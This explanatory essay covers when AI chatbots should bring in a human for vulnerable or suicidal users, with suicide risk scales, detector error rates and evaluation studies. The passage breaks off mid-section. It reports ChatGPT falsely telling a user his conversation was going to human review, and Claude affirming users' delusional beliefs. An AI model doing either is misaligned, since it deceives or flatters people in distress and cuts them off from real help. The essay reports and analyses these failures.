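# When AI systems should hand a conversation to a human because of user vulnerability

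## What counts as a handoff, and who counts as vulnerable?

A handoff is any step by which an AI system brings a human into a conversation or its aftermath. Hospitals and call centres have long used the word for one member of staff passing a patient or caller to another. AI systems now do some of that front-line work, including in settings where nobody planned for it. OpenAI's post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes people turning to ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, for life advice, coaching and support, some of them in serious mental distress. A system in that position can keep talking or bring someone in, and it can bring someone in in very different ways.

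### Six forms of handoff

In an invented conversation, a man opens a chat at eleven at night and asks for help with a letter to his landlord about late rent. The system drafts it. He adds that his wife used to handle the money, that she died in March, and that he has hardly slept since. A few messages later he writes that his daughter would be better off without him.

Referral is the mildest response that involves a human. The system tells the man about a source of help, such as a crisis line, and leaves him to contact it. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an online directory of helplines elsewhere. Referral is a borderline case of a handoff because if the man never calls, no human learns of the conversation.

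When a system offers a live transfer, it asks a man whose wife has died whether he would like to talk to a person now, and connects him only if he accepts. In a live transfer, the conversation passes to a counsellor, and a message in the window tells him that the counsellor has joined. If the counsellor can see the chat history, the man doesn't have to describe his wife's death again, but he may have described it only because he thought no human was reading.

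In human review, a trained person reads the flagged conversation and decides what to do, usually without speaking to him. He may see no change on his screen. In August 2025 OpenAI said that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban the account or refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. The procedure it described would not have sent this man's words to a reviewer.

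Third-party notification means telling a relative, friend or other chosen person that the man may need help. For example, his daughter might get a short text asking her to check on him. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar optional feature, in which a reviewer must approve the message first. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, points out that people seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. That belief is one reason the man might never call his daughter himself and might object to anyone else contacting her.

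Active rescue means sending emergency services to the user, with or without their consent. It requires knowing the user's location, which a text chat may not reveal.

Roughly speaking, each form in this sequence leaves the user with less control over who finds out and what they do about it. The order of the middle forms is debatable. The man might mind a review that ends in no action less than a stranger joining his chat unasked, because the review doesn't change his evening. The forms can also be combined, since a sensible operator would want a human to read the conversation before anyone texts the daughter or sends an ambulance.

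A chatbot can also generate a message announcing a handoff that has not happened. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of transcripts from Allan Brooks, whose delusions of saving the world had been fed by ChatGPT's replies for nearly a month. When Brooks finally wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT generated false assurances that the conversation was going to the company for review. Futurism reported that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review, yet Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the text convincing enough to wonder whether the product had changed. A user who believes such a message may stop looking for help elsewhere, so a handoff has to mean that the user can actually reach a human.

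### Staying in the conversation

The system can also keep talking with the man and try to support him, and it can refer him to other help as it does so. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample exchange with a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing and inserting thoughts. The model's reply acknowledges the fear, states that no aircraft can do this, and offers grounding exercises. It then suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, mentions 988, and ends by asking which part feels most frightening. In another sample, a user prefers talking to AI over real people, and the reply encourages human company without mentioning a crisis line.

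OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists compare the quality of replies from the October 2025 GPT-5 model and the older GPT-4o. On 630 hard cases about self-harm and suicide, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the newer model. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on models it has since replaced, and did not track what happened to people after they received a reply. The clinicians also agreed on whether a reply was desired only 71 to 77% of the time, so experts somewhat disagree about what a good reply is.

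Having the AI continue the conversation also carries a risk. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. By October the company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. That is a large improvement if it holds in ordinary use, though people in distress may talk for hours.

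### Acute crisis and vulnerability

An acute crisis is a state in which serious harm may follow within hours or days. Suicidal intent is the usual example. OpenAI gives another, of someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and enthusiastically tells the chatbot that they can drive around the clock. In August 2025 the company conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger or treat the message as playful.

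Vulnerability is broader than acute crisis. It covers any circumstances, brief or lasting, that make a person especially open to harm, such as bereavement, illness, debt, youth, or low confidence with money or forms. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, uses a similarly broad definition. The man in the example counts as vulnerable as soon as he mentions his wife's death and the unpaid rent. Whether he is in acute crisis depends on what he meant by his last message, and a sensible next step is to ask him.

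If he had never sent that message, he would still deserve plain language, no pressure to decide anything tonight, and perhaps a person who knows about rent arrears. But nobody would need to text his daughter, and most people would be insulted if a company alerted their family because they were widowed and behind on a bill. Vulnerability mostly calls for changing the service over weeks or months, with the person's agreement. An acute crisis leaves little time and may impair the judgement needed to agree. This is the main argument for letting a system do things in a crisis that would otherwise be intolerable.

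OpenAI's handling of teenagers follows this division. For age alone, it makes adjustments such as more frequent break reminders and quiet hours that parents can set, as it explained in July 2026. Signs of possible self-harm can prompt it to notify the parents.

The boundary between vulnerability and crisis is not always clear. Months of debt and grief can turn into a crisis in one evening, and a person can be in crisis without the system knowing of any vulnerability. Emotional reliance on a chatbot, meaning attachment to it at the expense of other people or obligations, looks more like a vulnerability than an emergency, but it could isolate a person from people who would notice an emergency.

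### Who the human is

The form of handoff also depends on who is available to receive it. If the man is writing to a general chatbot, nobody is on duty to talk to him, so the chatbot can easily refer him elsewhere but has no one to transfer him to. The company may employ reviewers, but they read conversations without joining them, and there may be far too few of them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the material. In August 2025, OpenAI was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, but cautioned that this would take time.

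In a mental health app with its own clinicians, the human might be someone who already treats the user and can read his record. That clinician can ask direct questions about suicide, judge the answers and call him the next day. Live transfer for an acute crisis makes the most sense in this setting. But at eleven at night, unless the app staffs the night shift, it gives him the same phone number a general chatbot would.

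A bank's call-centre staff can look at his account, stop a charge or arrange smaller payments, so they are more useful than a therapist for the rent problem. But they are poorly placed to assess what he said about his daughter. They need their own way to reach a crisis line or the emergency services for that, so a transfer from the bank's chatbot to a bank employee may be only the first of two handoffs.

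### How many people

The best-known figures come from the October 2025 post, in which OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's users show signs of trouble in a given week:

- About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.
- About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (a disturbance of thinking, belief or perception) or mania (unusual energy, grand ideas and little need for sleep).
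- About 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI calls such conversations extremely rare, and they are rare as a percentage of users. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society put the corresponding numbers at 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. These groups can overlap, so adding them could count some users twice. OpenAI also warned that the estimates might change substantially as its methods and users changed. The estimates are based on signs in text, so they include some people who were never at risk and miss anyone who was at risk but hid it.

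OpenAI does not seem to have updated the shares. Neither its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, nor its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, contains new ones, and NPR was still using the old data in September 2026. Meanwhile, the number of users has grown. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) attributes a figure of 1.2 billion active users to OpenAI's consumer product lead. If that is a weekly count, and if the shares have stayed the same (which is far from certain), that works out to 1.8 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 840,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

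The rates are lower for single messages. About 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, a third of the share for users, even though the message count included implicit indicators and the user count only explicit ones. The share was 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.03% for emotional attachment. Positive cases are therefore rarer for a detector that classifies one message at a time than for one that classifies a person's whole week.

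### Measuring the errors

The rarer it is for users to need a handoff, the less likely a detector's alarm is to be correct. In this invented example, the user needs a handoff in 20 of 1,000 conversations, and a detector sorts all 1,000 as follows.

| | Detector flags it | Detector leaves it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User needs a handoff | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| User does not need one | 49 | 931 | 980 |
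| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common true cases are among all conversations, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If the system acts on every flag, the 49 people who get a handoff without needing one are false positives, and the 2 who need one and get none are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags: 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone: 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, which is 18 of 67, or about 27%. So a detector with respectable scores is wrong in almost three of every four alarms. (Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. A detector that never flagged anybody would be right in 98% of these conversations, and useless.)

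The general relation is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If the base rate is 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for users with signs of suicidal planning or intent, the same detector's positive predictive value falls to about 2.6%, or one true case in every 38 flags. Among 800 million weekly users, it would correctly flag about 1.1 million people and wrongly flag about 40 million. For half of its flags to be correct, its specificity would have to rise from 95% to almost 99.9%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company calls positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall", and accepts that useful recall means tolerating some false positives.

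Setting the threshold, the estimated probability of need above which the system acts, means deciding how many needless flags to tolerate. Lowering it in the invented example might catch 19 of the 20 true cases but raise the number of needless flags from 49 to 98. A system can have a separate threshold for each form of handoff. Showing a helpline number to 40 million people who do not need it would be a nuisance, but no company could have humans read 40 million conversations a week or send an ambulance in response to each one.

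## Which signals should lead a system to consider a handoff?

The strongest signal is a user saying directly that they intend to die by suicide, know how they will do it, and plan to act soon. Most users reveal only part of this, and someone who wishes they could sleep and not wake up needs a different response from someone who has chosen when to die.

### Direct statements about suicide

Clinicians grade these statements with the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured interview that also comes as a short screener. The screener has five levels of suicidal thought in the past month and a separate question about action. An interviewer asks everyone about levels 1 and 2 and about action, but asks about levels 3 to 5 only if the person has had actual thoughts of killing themselves. The table takes its risk bands from the scale's own guidelines, as reported in *Columbia-Suicide Severity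 Rating Scale Screen Version* (Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues, 2022), and its responses from UCSF's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2022), a form for outpatient clinics.

| Level | What the person reports | Risk band | Suggested clinic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wishing to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up | Low | Refer to mental health care |
| 2 | Thoughts of killing themselves, with nothing more specific | Low | Refer to mental health care |
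| 3 | Thinking about how they might do it | Moderate | Refer to mental health care |
| 4 | Some intention of acting on the thoughts | High | Mental health consultation and safety precautions |
| 5 | Working out the details and intending to carry them out | High | Mental health consultation and safety precautions |
| Action | Having done, started or prepared something to end their life | High if in the past three months | Consultation and precautions if in the past three months, otherwise refer |

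A person at level 3 may have thought about a method of suicide but be sure they would never use it. Level 4 adds some intention to act, and level 5 adds a plan. The question about action covers preparations, such as writing a note or giving away valuables, and attempts that the person abandoned or someone else interrupted. The widower in the earlier example, who wrote that his daughter would be better off without him, hasn't clearly reached level 1, because he hasn't mentioned wanting to die.

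Intent and planning matter more than the mention of suicide because many more people think about suicide than prepare for it. *Identifying differences between those with suicidal ideation-with-action, compared to ideation alone* reports that 2.6% of people aged 15 and over in an Ontario community sample had thought about suicide in the past year, but only 0.5% had also planned or attempted it in that year. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Posner, Brown and colleagues, 2011) reports that among adolescents whose worst suicidal thoughts had ever included intent, with or without a plan, the risk of a later attempt was four times the risk associated with current suicidal thoughts. Self-injury and preparations may also predict attempts, according to *Widely used screening tool shown to successfully predict suicide attempts*, a summary of that research from the US National Institute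 of Mental Health.

The absence of a plan is weaker evidence of safety than its presence is of danger. *Methods and associations of suicidality in Kenyan high school students* covers 680 students who had had suicidal thoughts. Of those who had made a plan, 67% had attempted suicide, but so had 32% of those who had not. (These were past attempts, so the figures show an association and no forecast.)

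Bjureberg and colleagues tested the screener itself on 18,684 consecutive patients at Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department. Thirteen died by suicide within a week. Patients with recent suicidal behaviour had about six times the odds of dying by suicide in that time, though with so few deaths the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 20. A cut-off at level 3 had a sensitivity of 56.5% and a specificity of 75.6% for suicide within a week, so it missed more than four in ten of those who died. Of the 3,776 patients with a recorded score of 3 or higher, seven died by suicide in that week. Staff admitted about half of these patients to hospital, and treatment may have prevented other deaths, so seven probably understates how many were in danger. Even so, the score predicts suicide poorly for any one person, and British clinical guidelines advise against using such scales for that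 purpose. It is more useful for deciding what to ask next and how quickly to bring in a human.

A system should consider how soon the person might act, partly because a clinician who calls back in a few days can't help someone who means to act tonight. The Stockholm answers also predicted deaths within a week better than deaths within a year. In a randomly chosen pair of one patient who died and one who did not, the patient who died had the higher score 72% of the time for deaths within a week and 62% of the time for deaths within a year. If a user described a plan last spring, the system should therefore ask again now and not start an emergency response based on the old answer.

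Suicidal intent, a plan or recent action can justify an immediate live transfer if a counsellor is available, or an urgent human review if not. Active rescue requires more than a high level on the scale. At Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose trained volunteers counsel people by text message, a supervisor considers it when someone is in immediate danger and cannot calm down or agree on a plan for staying safe. A wish to be dead, with nothing further, justifies a direct question and a referral, but not a text to the user's family.

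Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool* describes its screening questions as plain ones that anyone can ask without mental health training. But Posner, Brent and colleagues (2010) caution in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* that the finding ultimately depends on the judgement of the person administering the scale. A system can ask a user whether they have thought of killing themselves, and probably should when there are signs that they have. However, it has less information for judging the answer than an interviewer who can hear a long pause before the "no". It also can't assume that a user who doesn't mention suicidal thoughts has none, because many patients do not volunteer them due to stigma, as *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* notes.

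### Indirect language

Users who avoid the word "suicide" may write that they are a burden, that nothing is fun any more, or that they feel trapped. In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) looked for language that distinguishes people who want to die from people whom counsellors judge to be in immediate danger. They compared two groups of Crisis Text Line conversations from 2017 to 2022, excluding the two main pandemic years. In the first group, texters had expressed suicidal desire but had no plan, means or time frame. The second group consisted of conversations that had led to a request for emergency services.

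For each conversation, a program measured how closely the wording resembled phrases, such as "I'm a burden," that clinicians had chosen as typical of 49 known risk factors. A second model then learned from 3,500 conversations, half from each group, which features told the groups apart. The researchers tested it on another 2,358 conversations, of which 206 (9%) had led to an emergency intervention.

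Accuracy was measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores the base rate. The model scored about 0.52 on the first quarter of the messages and 0.62 on whole conversations, and it did nearly as well with three quarters of the messages as with all of them. These scores are clearly better than chance, but how much better is uncertain because the published chart gives a base rate of 0.22, while the test set's was 0.09.

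Mentions of lethal means were by far the most useful feature, contributing about 28 times as much as hopelessness. Next came a category that includes substance use, then how much the texter wrote compared with the counsellor, and then mentions of police or prison. Depressed mood and anxiety were also in the top ten. Talk of active suicidal thoughts and planning ranked only eighteenth, presumably because everyone in both groups had expressed suicidal desire.

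Some of this ranking follows from how the researchers built the groups. They excluded anyone with means from the lower-risk group, so mentions of means inevitably separated the two. Mentions of the police may come partly from counsellors and texters discussing a rescue. Neither group included people in between, such as someone with a plan who could agree to stay safe, though a live system would have to handle them constantly. The model also predicted a supervisor's decision rather than an attempt. The finding about who writes more is less circular, since a user writing a lot could be a sign of urgency. But chatbots write far longer replies than crisis counsellors do, so the ratio would need recalibrating.

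A system can also miss indirect language because its training data had too little of it. In a separate test, Low and colleagues trained a detector on a general-purpose psychological word list to recognise 13 kinds of problem in crisis conversations. The detector separated the problems well, but on average it recognised only 77% of the phrases that clinicians considered obvious, and for one problem only 40%. The researchers also warn that a model built on Western social media may misread people from cultures that express distress through physical complaints. A hint is therefore enough reason to ask a question, and several hints together justify a referral and perhaps human review. A hint is too weak to justify telling a third party, even if a detector gives it a high score.

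### Other acute dangers

There is much less evidence on acute signals other than suicidal ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how they look in ordinary chats. The study used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. It examined how AI use might distort people's beliefs, values and actions, and many of the worst cases involved what looked like delusions.

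In one group of conversations, users treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Others came to believe they were prophets or gods. Users often asked whether they were crazy, and Claude often assured them that their beliefs were right. Most conversations with distorted beliefs escalated, and some users later ended relationships, moved house or confronted the supposed conspirators.

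A strange belief alone is weak evidence of psychosis, since many people hold one and are otherwise well. Growing certainty is stronger evidence, particularly if the user treats every new event as confirmation. Sleepless nights and sudden large risks are stronger signs of possible mania than high spirits. These signs justify a calm, honest reply and a suggestion to see a doctor or talk to a trusted person. If the user intends to act on the belief, such as by confronting a supposed persecutor or stopping a medicine, a human should get involved quickly. A model that has agreed with the user for fifty messages is also in a poor position to judge the situation, which is another reason to have someone new read the conversation.

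When a user is being abused, some people may be unsafe to contact. Sharma and colleagues put ongoing physical abuse in their highest category of vulnerability, but a notification to a relative could reach the abuser, who could also see a helpline message left open on a shared phone. The system should ask whether the user can talk safely and refer them to a specialist service. Immediate violence calls for the emergency services. For danger to others, the useful distinctions are similar to those for suicide. "I hate my brother" doesn't express an intent to harm him, but a human needs to read the conversation at once if the user names a target and a day and has access to a weapon.

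A user with an eating disorder may not sound distressed. In an example from Sharma and colleagues' classification guide, someone who is eating dangerously little feels wonderful and asks for meal plans to keep it up. The request itself is the signal, and it justifies declining the plan, explaining why and encouraging medical care. Fainting or chest pain would make it an emergency. Intoxication mostly makes other signals more urgent, because a drunk person may act on a thought they would resist sober. It can also be a medical emergency itself. If a user writes that a friend has drunk too much and will not wake up, the system can tell them to call an ambulance without first assessing anyone's state of mind.

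### Slower signals

Sharma and colleagues defined vulnerability as a state of compromised capacity for full autonomy that makes a user more susceptible to harm or disempowerment through AI. They instructed the classifying model to sort conversations into four levels:

- None: the user is stable, with adequate support and ordinary stress.
- Mild: the user has a single stressor and is coping, for example by seeing friends after a breakup.
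- Moderate: the user is in significant distress, or several problems are compounding. One example has almost daily migraines, a punishing job and no friends in a new city.
- Severe: the user is in acute crisis or nearly total isolation, can barely function, or may not be safe.

The model rated about one conversation in 300 as severe. That would be about 300,000 a day if a large chatbot has 100 million daily conversations, as the researchers assumed. When they compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level. That is a generous test on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

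Sharma and colleagues' rules class any suicidal thought as severe, even a passive one, while the Columbia guidelines put a wish to be dead in the low-risk band. The two scales measure different things. Someone who wishes they were dead may be very open to influence but unlikely to attempt suicide tonight, so a system that sent every severe case to the emergency services would be misusing the label.

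Severe cases typically involved several crises at once, such as bereavement on top of illness, legal trouble and the loss of a home. Across moderate and severe cases, isolation and relationship trouble were the most common factors, followed closely by mental health problems. Most of these users had some human support, but with gaps, and most conversations had no explicit self-harm content. The gaps are a reason to refer the user to someone who can deal with the underlying trouble, such as a doctor, a housing adviser or an old friend. The case for offering a live transfer grows as problems accumulate, but the choice should stay with the user as long as they are safe. Signs of money trouble also belong in this group.

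The researchers judge reliance on the AI mainly by what happens when it is unavailable. They count signs such as panic during an outage or being unable to choose lunch without asking the AI, but not long conversations, daily use or gratitude. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user had no working human support left. That can justify encouraging the user to seek other contacts and, in an app with clinicians, a routine review. Abruptly cutting the user off would be a perverse response.

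The main weakness of these findings is that Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately. Isolation and reliance develop over months, and a single chat reveals them only if the user mentions them. A product that remembers past conversations could detect the trend, but storing them would considerably reduce users' privacy.

### Age, impairment and asking for a person

Youth is a reason to act on weaker evidence. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* describes a four-item screener, the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, on which one "yes" or one unanswered question counts as a positive result. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* reports that children's emergency departments usually count any recent suicidal thought as positive. Sharma and colleagues similarly raise the rating for under-18s by about one level.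 But age alone doesn't make a case an emergency. A sixteen-year-old who is nervous about a college essay and has a school counsellor helping is rated only mild.

Cognitive impairment should also lower the threshold for a handoff. The Columbia scale has a separate version for people with cognitive impairments, who may misread a question or lose track of when something happened. A system should ask simpler questions, check that the user has understood, and offer a person sooner. It should not treat dementia or a learning disability as a crisis, or assume that the user cannot make decisions. For both groups, the threshold should fall most for the gentler forms of handoff, because sending police to a confused or frightened person on weak evidence could do serious harm.

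A user's request for a human, such as "can I talk to a real person?", is enough to justify a live transfer where one is available. The system doesn't have to estimate the user's risk first, and the user shouldn't have to pretend to be in crisis to get through. If no live transfer is available, the system should say so and refer the user elsewhere. Because the request indicates little about urgency, the system may still need to ask whether the user is safe while they wait.

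### Signals that mislead

Someone who writes "this spreadsheet makes me want to die" and then asks about a formula almost certainly just wants help with the formula. But people sometimes joke about things they mean, so the system should ask gently if the joke keeps returning or stops sounding like a joke. Similarly, a novelist can write a suicidal character without being suicidal, and a system can help with the scene while leaving out methods. It should more strongly suspect that the user is writing about themselves if "she" changes to "I", or if the character has the same job and debts as the user and has also lost a wife.

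Nurses, students and worried parents may ask about suicide for work, for an essay or on someone else's behalf, so a system can't infer a user's own state from the topic alone, although a worried parent may need a referral for their child. Expressions of grief are harder to interpret. "I can't imagine life without her" is an ordinary thing to write after a funeral, but "I want to be with her" could be a figure of speech or a wish to be dead. A system can ask which the user means, and should continue the conversation if the answer is reassuring.

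A customer angry about poor service may use the same words as someone in danger. A bank customer who types in capitals that the bank is killing them probably needs a human who can reverse a fee rather than one who handles crises. Typing style is generally a poor guide to distress, and Sharma and colleagues instruct their classifier not to treat typos or fragmented sentences as signs of it. They also exclude chosen solitude, well-managed chronic illness and past trauma from which the user has recovered.

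### One message in three contexts

Suppose a user writes, "I won't need this after Friday." The message has a time frame and no mention of suicide.

Suppose a woman asks in a bank's chat window how to close her account. She has a new job in Toronto and flies on Saturday. "This" refers to the account, so the system should help her close it and has no reason to ask about suicide.

Suppose a man asks a chat system how to move all his savings to his daughter and whether she would see the money at once, then adds that he is tired of being a burden. Each detail has an innocent explanation, but together they resemble preparation for suicide by a set time. The system should ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself, and alert a trained member of staff while it waits for his answer. If he explains that he is moving into his daughter's house on Friday, the system can call off the alert.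 If he says yes, it should transfer him live to someone who can assess him before anyone returns to his question about the savings.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old who has been writing to a general chatbot every night about bullying at school implies that the conversations will end on Friday. She may be starting with a counsellor, changing schools or saying goodbye. Her age and her reliance on the chatbot don't show which, but they make a wrong guess more harmful, so the system should ask what happens on Friday and whether she has thought about ending her life. If she changes the subject, the system should treat the missing answer as a reason to bring in a person, as the youth screener does.

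## How reliably can models detect these signals?

In tests constructed by researchers, the best detectors catch explicit statements about suicide nearly every time. They are much worse at judging how serious a statement is, and chatbots that recognise a crisis often omit part of the response a clinician would want. There is little evidence from real conversations. The largest audit cited here covers 20,000 conversations, but its best estimate of the share of cases a detector catches is based on only six cases.

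### Single messages

The simplest version of the task is to decide from one message whether the writer is in crisis. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter made by the health technology company Verily. The filter is a language model with detailed clinical instructions. It flags messages that show a crisis of any kind and assigns each of them to one or more of eight categories. The researchers used language models to write 1,800 test messages, half of them crises, and two clinicians checked the labels.

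The filter flagged 891 of the 900 crisis messages and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 900, for a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. The table shows how well it recognised each category. The last column gives results for OpenAI's general moderation tool, which developers use to catch content that breaks usage policies. Nelson and colleagues counted a message as caught if that tool flagged it for any reason.

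| Category | Filter: sensitivity | Filter: specificity | Filter: positive predictive value | OpenAI moderation tool: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 94.4% | 99.0% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Self-harm | 93.9% | 99.6% | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| Violence towards others | 99.2% | 99.5% | 93.7% | 91.6% |
| Abuse | 98.5% | 99.0% | 88.6% | 49.3% |
| Psychosis | 96.2% | 99.5% | 94.0% | 20.8% |
| Substance misuse | 94.2% | 99.3% | 92.1% | 35.0% |
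| Eating disorders | 88.0% | 99.8% | 97.3% | 27.2% |
| Neglect | 94.7% | 99.3% | 89.9% | 9.7% |

Most of the filter's category errors would do little harm, because a suicidal message misfiled under self-harm still gets a flag. Only nine crisis messages got no flag, and the published counts imply that five of those involved eating disorders, three suicide and one neglect. The moderation tool's low scores are partly due to its scope, since OpenAI did not design it to detect neglect or psychosis. Still, a developer who relied on that tool alone would miss about a third of the suicidal messages.

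The test is easy, though. About 91% of the crisis messages state the danger outright. The non-crisis topics the researchers list, such as appointment times and insurance bills, don't include grief, fiction or dark jokes, so we can infer little from the specificity figure about the messages a filter is most likely to mistake for a crisis.

On 794 messages from an outside dataset about suicide and self-harm, the filter's sensitivity stayed high at 98.2%, but its specificity fell to 85.9%. That drop matters a great deal when crises are rare. If one message in 200 were a crisis, Nelson and colleagues project that 38.3% of the filter's flags would be correct at the error rates from Verily's own data, but only 3.4% at the error rates from the outside data. They are open about this problem and conclude that a human has to check the alerts. Verily paid for the study and employs all but one of the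 researchers.

### Grading severity

Knowing that a message concerns suicide doesn't settle which form of handoff it calls for. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested whether models can grade severity as a clinician would. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and a psychiatrist sorted them into four levels based on the Columbia scale:

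- Indicator: the post mentions suicide without any sign that the writer is personally at risk.
- Ideation: the writer has passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress but no plan.
- Behavior: the writer is considering how to act, has the means, or conveys urgency or intent.
- Attempt: the writer describes a past or imminent attempt, or says goodbye.

The researchers compared methods by macro F1. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1 (their harmonic mean), and macro F1 averages it over the four levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Random guessing would score about 0.24. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.395. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap general model, scored 0.562 when given the psychiatrist's written definitions.

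The moderation tool did well at the coarser task of separating the two more severe levels from the two milder ones, with an F1 of 0.860, slightly better than Haiku's 0.836. But it put too many posts in the top level, including 21 of the 54 ideation posts and 69 of the 123 behavior posts. A system that sent help according to these scores would treat many people who wish they were dead as if they were about to act.

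Ideation was the hardest level for every kind of method, with F1 scores between 0.154 and 0.324 for the moderation tool and the prompted models. Krishnan and colleagues think that the text alone often doesn't show where ordinary distress ends and passive suicidal thinking begins. More capable models didn't solve this. The far more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 0.520 overall, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.505. Asking Haiku to reason before answering lowered its score to 0.435, although it helped on a separate set of short, clean sentences written by a clinician. Worked examples didn't raise macro F1 much either, but with 32 of them the model's wrong answers were closer to the right level.

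The comparison's reliability is debatable because the same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, labelled the posts and wrote the prompt, which gives a model following his prompt an advantage in matching his labels. Two other psychiatrists labelled 20 of the posts and never differed from each other or from him by more than one level. That is reassuring, but it covers only 4% of the data. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that convert the moderation tool's scores into levels by hand, so better cut-offs might narrow the gap. I would put more weight on the finding about ideation, since that difficulty persisted whichever method was used.

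### Whole conversations

A chatbot has to notice a crisis during a conversation and then respond to it. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) validated an automated test of this, called VERA-MH, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. A language model plays a user with a given level of suicide risk and talks to a chatbot for up to 20 turns. Another model, the judge, then rates whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, stayed supportive and kept within the limits of an AI.

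Three clinicians also rated each of 90 such conversations. Their agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, so it did about as well as another clinician would. It was less good at catching the worst behaviour, giving the "high potential for harm" rating to between 77% and 85% of the replies that the clinicians had rated that way, depending on which model acted as judge. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and a high potential for harm.

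The chatbots' most frequent serious failure was not finding out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. The GPT-4o judge gave half of the 90 conversations the harmful rating for this reason. The makers of the three chatbots tested, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, have since replaced them. Spring Health, a mental health company, developed the test and employs the researchers.

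*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and many more of them. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and prepared a list of criteria for a good reply to each. A language model drafted most of the lists, and the clinicians reworded nearly nine in ten of its criteria. Three judge models then checked the final replies of 25 chatbots against the lists. The best chatbot satisfied 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median one 71.4%.

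The median chatbot met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising a crisis, but one met only 20.2%. Chatbots that recognised a crisis didn't always refer the user to the right help. In 35.3% of the conversations where a chatbot met every recognition criterion, it missed at least one criterion about sources of help, such as the particular crisis service the situation called for. Even for the strongest model, the figure was 15.9%.

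Few of the incomplete replies in that 35.3% left the user without any referral. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them and found that 94.5% of the conversations included some route to human help, and 77% included a named crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% included no route at all, so if the sample is representative, a chatbot that recognised a crisis failed to refer the user anywhere about 2% of the time. Much more often, the referral was generic or lacked a step that the clinician wanted.

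The chatbots' scores were also nearly the same whether the user was contemplating suicide, planning it or acting on it, although a clinician would want the responses to become more urgent. One product returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those where the user was becoming agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, so its safety filter seems to have been triggered by the wrong signals.

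*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examined the step from suicidal thoughts to a plan. It compared general chatbots with companion apps, which offer users an ongoing relationship with an artificial character. A language model simulated six users, from a teenager to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Half concerned suicidal thoughts and half an explicit suicide plan.

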